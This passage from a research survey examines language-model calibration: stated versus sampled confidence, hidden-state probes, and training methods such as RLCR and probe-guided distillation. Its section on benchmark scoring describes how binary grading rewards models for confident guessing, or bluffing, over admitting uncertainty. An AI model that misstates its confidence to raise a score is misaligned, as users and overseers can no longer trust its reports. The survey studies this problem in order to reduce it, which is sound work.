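If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, it might still help by teaching the model to describe its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found early support for this in five assistants that are now obsolete. They compared stated confidence with the models' answer probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples because the companies didn't provide token probabilities. These are the results on TriviaQA when a model gave one guess and a probability:

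| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Selective accuracy is a model's average accuracy as it answers more and more of the questions, starting with those where it is most confident. It is higher when right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale of the scores.

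Stated confidence was better calibrated than the sampled scores in all five models, which is the result later papers usually cite, but its selective accuracy was lower in three of them. Part of that gap arose because the sampling method returned the most common of ten answers, which made it more accurate, while stated confidence came with a single guess. Even so, the advantage of stated confidence was mostly in the scale of its scores, not in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. For the Claude models, a setting that discards less likely tokens also put the sampled scores at a disadvantage, because it makes samples agree more than they would if drawn from the model's full probabilities.

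Tian and colleagues improved the model's stated probabilities further by asking for several guesses first. On a set of science questions, asking for four guesses lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065, though its selective accuracy rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence remained far too high, with a calibration error of 0.389 when the model was asked for a single guess.

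Stated confidence has not kept this advantage on harder questions. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 SimpleQA questions and found that it nearly always stated close to complete certainty. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.251 and 0.825 for agreement among samples. Differences in accuracy probably explain much of the change in calibration, as they did in the comparisons across model sizes, because the 2023 models answered most trivia questions correctly. Stated confidence was also worse calibrated after instruction tuning in the study of 30 open models.

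A low calibration error can be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of 0.000 for stated confidence, one of the lowest in the newer results, apparently because it got every question wrong and its recorded confidence was always zero.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way developers score models encourages bluffing. Most of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining. Guessing never lowers the expected score, however unsure the model is, so a developer who selects models by these scores will favor the ones that always answer.

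Penalizing errors can make declining to answer score better than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0, then a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) from answering. This is positive only when p is above k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, for example, the penalty should be 3 points.

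Suppose that on a 100-question test a model knows 60 answers for certain and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40 (invented numbers). If it answers everything, it can expect 70 right and 30 wrong:

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
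| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

The honest policy scores 10 points lower under ordinary scoring and 80 points higher under the strictest rule. The table also shows how much an internal signal of uncertainty improves the score. A second model with the same 70% accuracy, but no way to tell which of its answers are guesses, can only answer everything or nothing. Its best scores are 70, 60, 40 and 0 as the penalty rises. With no penalty, it does as well as the model that can recognize its own guesses, so training on accuracy alone does not reward using that ability. With a penalty of 3, the ability adds 60 points.

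Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be to answer rather than decline. Instructions alone may have little effect, since GPT-4o followed such confidence thresholds only loosely in the abstention experiments described earlier.

### From incentives to hidden states

The scoring argument is arithmetic about behavior, so it is hard to dispute. The evidence on whether it explains the gap between internal signals and outputs is uneven.

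The last stage of Tülu 3's training is closest to the incentive in the argument, because it rewards correct replies and gives no credit for admitting doubt. Confident errors rose from 621 to 852 during that stage, but they had already risen from 63 to 621 during the previous two, which train the model to imitate worked examples and preferred replies instead of scoring its answers as right or wrong. *AbstentionBench* supports the argument better, since the models it tested abstained less after reasoning training. Developers usually train reasoning with rewards for correct final answers, so the argument predicts this change, though other differences in training could have contributed.

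Human preferences could produce similar behavior for a different reason. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a bias against hedged text in the preference data used for post-training. If people simply like assertive replies, penalizing errors on benchmarks would not remove the pressure to sound assertive.

GPT-2 and the Classical Chinese model rarely expressed doubt about unfamiliar questions, even though neither had gone through any training that rewarded right answers. That incentive therefore can't be why models rarely express doubt after pretraining. Scoring rules may explain why post-training fails to teach models to admit ignorance, or teaches them to do it too rarely.

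None of this evidence shows that the incentive destroys internal signals. The argument requires only that a model guess when it is unsure, which it can do with its hidden states intact. Mistral's probe scores hardly changed after heavy DPO. Miao and Ungar could still lower the very high ratings of an instruction-tuned Llama by steering its hidden states, which also suggests that the signals survive. The fall in Nemotron's AUROC does not show that a signal was lost, because the AUROC was computed from sampled answers and nobody in that study probed the model.

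A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with a penalty for errors and one without. If probes detected uncertainty equally well in both copies, but only the copy trained with the penalty declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, the penalty would be affecting only how the model expresses uncertainty. If the probes also did worse on the copy trained without the penalty, that training would be discarding the information itself.

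## Steering and training models to report the internal signal

If a model's hidden states contain information about uncertainty that its outputs lack, it should be possible to connect the two. Miao and Ungar did this by steering, but their method needs a probe to run alongside the model and supply the number. Other researchers have trained models to give better confidence ratings on their own. If this training works by connecting the ratings to a signal that was already there, then the model had the information before but didn't report it. But training also teaches a model new things, so good ratings afterwards don't prove that the information was there before.

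### Three possible effects of training

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and rates every answer at 95%. After training, its ratings average 70% and its ECE has fallen from 0.25 to almost zero. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The model reports an existing signal. Its hidden states already separated guesses from facts it knew, and its ratings now follow that difference.
- It learns a new predictor. From marked answers, it might learn that it is usually wrong about sports, even if nothing in its hidden states separated its guesses about sports from its knowledge.
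- It merely lowers its numbers, and now gives 70% every time.

The third is easy to detect because AUROC doesn't rise. The first two both raise AUROC, so it takes more controls to tell them apart:

| Control | Existing signal | New predictor | Lower numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on familiar kinds of question | Rises | Rises | No change |
| AUROC on new subjects | Mostly keeps its gain | Loses much of its gain | No change |
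| Same training with targets shuffled between questions | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Ratings fall just as much |
| Another model trained on the same targets | Learns them less well | Learns them about as well | Learns them about as well |
| Steering along a signal found before training | Ratings follow it more closely than before | Little change | Little change |

The last two controls would be the most informative, but the studies below rely mainly on the first three. A trained model could also show a mixture of all three effects.

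### Training on a probe's scores

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe to prepare training data, so that the finished model wouldn't need one. They call this probe-guided self-distillation because the model learns from edited copies of its own responses. They tested it on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B:

1. They fitted a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model's answer would be right. It read the hidden state at the end of the written reasoning, just before the answer.
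2. The model answered each training question 20 times, with a confidence rating from 1 to 100.
3. The probe scored every response.
4. The researchers replaced the model's ratings with the probe's scores, both in the reasoning and after the answer. They left the answers alone, even wrong ones.
5. A second model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to a 35.
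6. They trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

In one response, Qwen named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and rated its confidence at 85%. The probe gave this answer a score of 0.665, so the researchers changed both mentions of 85 to 66.

These are the results for Qwen3-14B. The new datasets are three other sets of factual questions, and their scores are averages:

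| Version | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original ratings, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained without relabelling | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on the share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

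The control without relabelling had almost the same training but kept the model's original numbers, and its ECE barely improved, so the improvement came from the probe's scores rather than the extra training.

AUROC also rose, so training did more than lower the model's stated confidence. Lower confidence still explains much of the fall in ECE on the new datasets, where the original model was right only 26% of the time. Training cut the Brier score from 0.468 to 0.147, but the original model would have achieved most of that improvement, scoring about 0.17, if it had always stated its average accuracy on each dataset.

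The best evidence that the signal already exists in the model comes from comparing training targets. In one control, the researchers replaced the model's rating for each question with the share of its sampled answers that were correct. These shares estimated the model's accuracy more closely than the probe did, but training on them produced a worse-calibrated model. Combining the probe's ranking with the shares' values lowered ECE on the new datasets from 0.228 to 0.145, while combining the shares' ranking with the probe's values left it at 0.233. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because its hidden states encode it. The shares also contain variation that the hidden states don't encode, which the model can only memorize question by question.

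This is plausible, but scores from any simple predictor might be easier to learn than a noisy count, even if they came from another model's hidden states. The main experiment also probed the reasoning model but started training from the base version. Xi and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether a model can learn to state its own signal by starting from the reasoning model itself. The results on new datasets were similar, with an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774.

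A probe may not be necessary, though. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final rating directly on whether answers were right, reached a higher AUROC on the new datasets (0.815) and a similar ECE (0.125). But it made the responses less coherent. When the model also gave a rating in its reasoning, the final rating differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

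The signal mostly reflects which questions the model can answer rather than which of its answers are right. When Qwen's samples for the same question included both right and wrong answers, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the trained model didn't detect these mistakes either.

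### Predicting consistency instead of truth

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, also found that models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy before training. They trained ten open models to estimate their chance of success on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They then tested the models on categories of questions left out of the training set. Accuracy was measured as the probability the model gave to the right option. Its correlation with stated confidence rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

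These two figures come from different forms of report. The untrained models wrote a percentage. After training, the researchers read the estimate from a linear probe at the end of the network, trained together with a small set of added weights. The modified networks could no longer answer questions. The increase therefore doesn't show how much stated confidence improved, and a probe on the unmodified models would have been a better baseline.

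The more interesting result is what the trained estimates followed. Yax and colleagues compared them with the consistency of the model's answers, defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each (invented numbers), its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right but only 0.01 if it is wrong.

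On new medical topics, one Qwen model's estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower because it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were given science and medical questions, their estimates followed consistency again.

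We should expect this if a model can't recognize the wrong answers it gives consistently. Its best estimate for any question is then its average accuracy at that level of consistency, which rises with consistency. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects, so they seem to be using a signal they already had. They learned to follow accuracy later and only on familiar kinds of question, as we would expect if they were learning a new predictor. A probe at the middle of the network also followed consistency but mostly failed to follow accuracy. The consistency signal therefore isn't just a trace of the output probabilities at the last layer. It could still be a property of the question that another model would detect equally well, which the experiment didn't test.

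Some methods train for consistency directly. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) trained models to state an uncertainty that matches how widely their sampled answers spread. They measured this spread with a form of entropy that treats answers such as "52" and "53" as different even though they look alike. On TriviaQA, the half of answers with the lowest stated uncertainty were right 65% of the time after this training, compared with 44% when the researchers simply asked for a rating. The stated uncertainty was evidently more useful for ranking answers, but this objective does not reward a model for expressing uncertainty when it gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

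### A planned failure and an unplanned rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* studied Gemma 3 4B with a preregistered method and stopping criteria. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence ratings were near the maximum. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.837 for a probe at a middle layer.

In the planned experiment, the model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each question's target confidence rating depended on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false statements. But nearly all of these had high targets, so the training data had almost no examples of low confidence. With this training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result met the criterion for stopping.

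The later experiments were unplanned. When the researcher put back the other 893 questions and repeated the training, AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with shuffled targets gave an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format of a rating wasn't enough to produce the gain. The ratings were almost always either 5% or 95%. Of the answers rated 5%, 22.3% were correct, compared with 77.1% of those rated 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The model's accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, so its answers had changed along with its ratings.

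The study describes its targets as the model's own consistency, with no outside judge of correctness, but the researcher needed an answer key to count the right answers. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%, even though the model was perfectly consistent. The model may therefore have learned a new way to predict which trivia questions it gets wrong. The shuffled control can't rule this out, because training needs correct targets whether the model is learning a new predictor or learning to report an existing signal.

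On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The comparison with shuffled targets is weak there because the model trained on them gave only 66 usable answers to 498 questions. The evidence for the improvement from training also comes from one small model and a single training run, and needs a planned replication.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward good ratings directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a method called RLCR, in which each response earns

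R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a rating of 60% earns 0.36 on average and a rating of 95% only 0.24. The best possible average is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

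They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only right answers:

| Score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
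| Token probability, ordinary reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Last-layer probe, ordinary reward | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was about the same after both kinds of training. The better AUROC shows that RLCR did more than lower the model's confidence ratings. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities already ranked answers as well as RLCR's ratings did, so the reward may have taught the model to state information that was already available in its outputs. But RLCR's ratings did better than token probabilities on the other datasets, and much better than the probe on every dataset. Either the model learned something new, or a last-layer probe was a poor way to find information the model already had. For example, the model could have learned to check whether the paragraphs contain the evidence, which any good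 reader could do.

The same reward had a different effect on Qwen3-8B, which already had reasoning training. Wang and colleagues found that RLCR lowered the model's ECE without raising its AUROC, which is the third outcome. On a harder set of math problems, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They trace this to the model's tendency to give a few high ratings. Reinforcement learning only adjusts a model on responses it produces, and they prove that the adjustment to each rating is proportional to how often the model already gives it. If the model gives a rating of 30% once in a thousand responses, training has very few chances to teach it when 30% is right.

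To fix this, the researchers train the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The target rating for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result for that response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 answers to a question were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The researchers also use equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of ratings. The extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried.

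*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), a newer follow-up, changes the reward to compare each confidence rating with the model's ratings on other questions. The method sorts a batch of answers by confidence and finds the lowest threshold above which no more than a set share of answers, such as 5%, are wrong. Right answers earn a reward for being above the threshold and wrong ones for being below it. Two further rewards encourage the model to use a variety of numbers in its ratings.

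The main measure is the largest share of questions a model can answer with an error rate of at most 5%, when its answers are taken in order of confidence, highest first. On math, this share was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with the new method. After training on HotpotQA, it rose from 12.3% to 23.6% on other datasets.

The math result probably exaggerates the difference. If a model gives its top rating to many answers and more than 5% of them are wrong, the share can fall to zero even when the rest of the ranking is good. A measure that averages over all thresholds improved less, from 19.3 to 12.5 (lower is better). A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of a model with ordinary rewards, scored 12.8. Much of the information needed to rank math answers therefore seems to be available to an outside reader, and good ratings don't require access to an internal signal.

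### Using ambiguity signals

All of these methods aim to predict whether an answer is right. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, studied ambiguity instead. They paired ambiguous sentences, such as "John and Anna are married", with clear versions, such as "John and Anna are married to each other". For each of four types of ambiguity, they subtracted the average hidden state for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones to get a direction. Steering along these directions changed the models' yes-or-no judgements of ambiguity somewhat more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

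Steering could also create doubt where there was none. When the researchers asked for the current Dalai Lama's birth year and added an ambiguity vector, the model called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a successor born in 1965.

Their training method, DART, uses the directions as a constraint. For each example, it minimizes

(1 − p) × (loss on the right answer) + p × (squared change in the hidden state outside the ambiguity directions)

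where p is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer. If the model already favors the right answer, the loss mainly discourages changes outside the ambiguity directions. Otherwise, the model mainly learns the answer. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, where the combined score measures both calibration and usefulness for deciding which answers to trust:

| Version | Calibration error | Combined score | Answer F1 |
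|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Using the ambiguity directions reduced calibration error a little further but hardly changed the combined score. The loss only limits changes in other directions and doesn't reward the model for using the ambiguity signal.

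Confidence in this table is the average token probability of the answer. The effects on stated confidence were generally smaller. For this model, DART improved the combined score for stated confidence on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA. Nikas and colleagues caution that their results don't prove they found representations of ambiguity itself. They didn't separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty, and they didn't cover questions that are merely vague.

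*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) connects an ambiguity signal to behaviour more directly. It tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on questions about pictures, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. In one dataset, a good response to an ambiguous question was to ask which man the user meant, and in the other it was to describe what each man is holding.

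When prompted and steered to clarify or list, the models did so on 86.4% of ambiguous questions but also on 66.3% of clear ones. The researchers then steered them towards clarifying or listing only when a linear classifier of hidden states predicted ambiguity, and towards a direct answer otherwise. The rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%, and d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.6. The share of questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. It was about 56% when the direction was chosen at random and 88% when it was based on the true labels.

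So these models can ask for clarification selectively if they are told when to. But the classifier used the hidden states of only one of them, Qwen3-VL, and its predictions controlled all three. The other two improved by similar amounts without using their own internal signals. The classifier may also rely partly on wording, since the clarification dataset's ambiguous questions are clear ones with details removed or blurred.

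Riedler and colleagues name the classifier's errors, noisy labels and the narrow range of models as limitations. The classifier's accuracy was 93.8% on the listing dataset but only 77.2% on the clarification dataset, where its mistakes caused most of the failures. A person also checked 50 of each model's responses to ambiguous questions in the listing dataset. Of these, 9 to 16 per model acknowledged the ambiguity by listing several possibilities, as intended, but got facts about the picture wrong.
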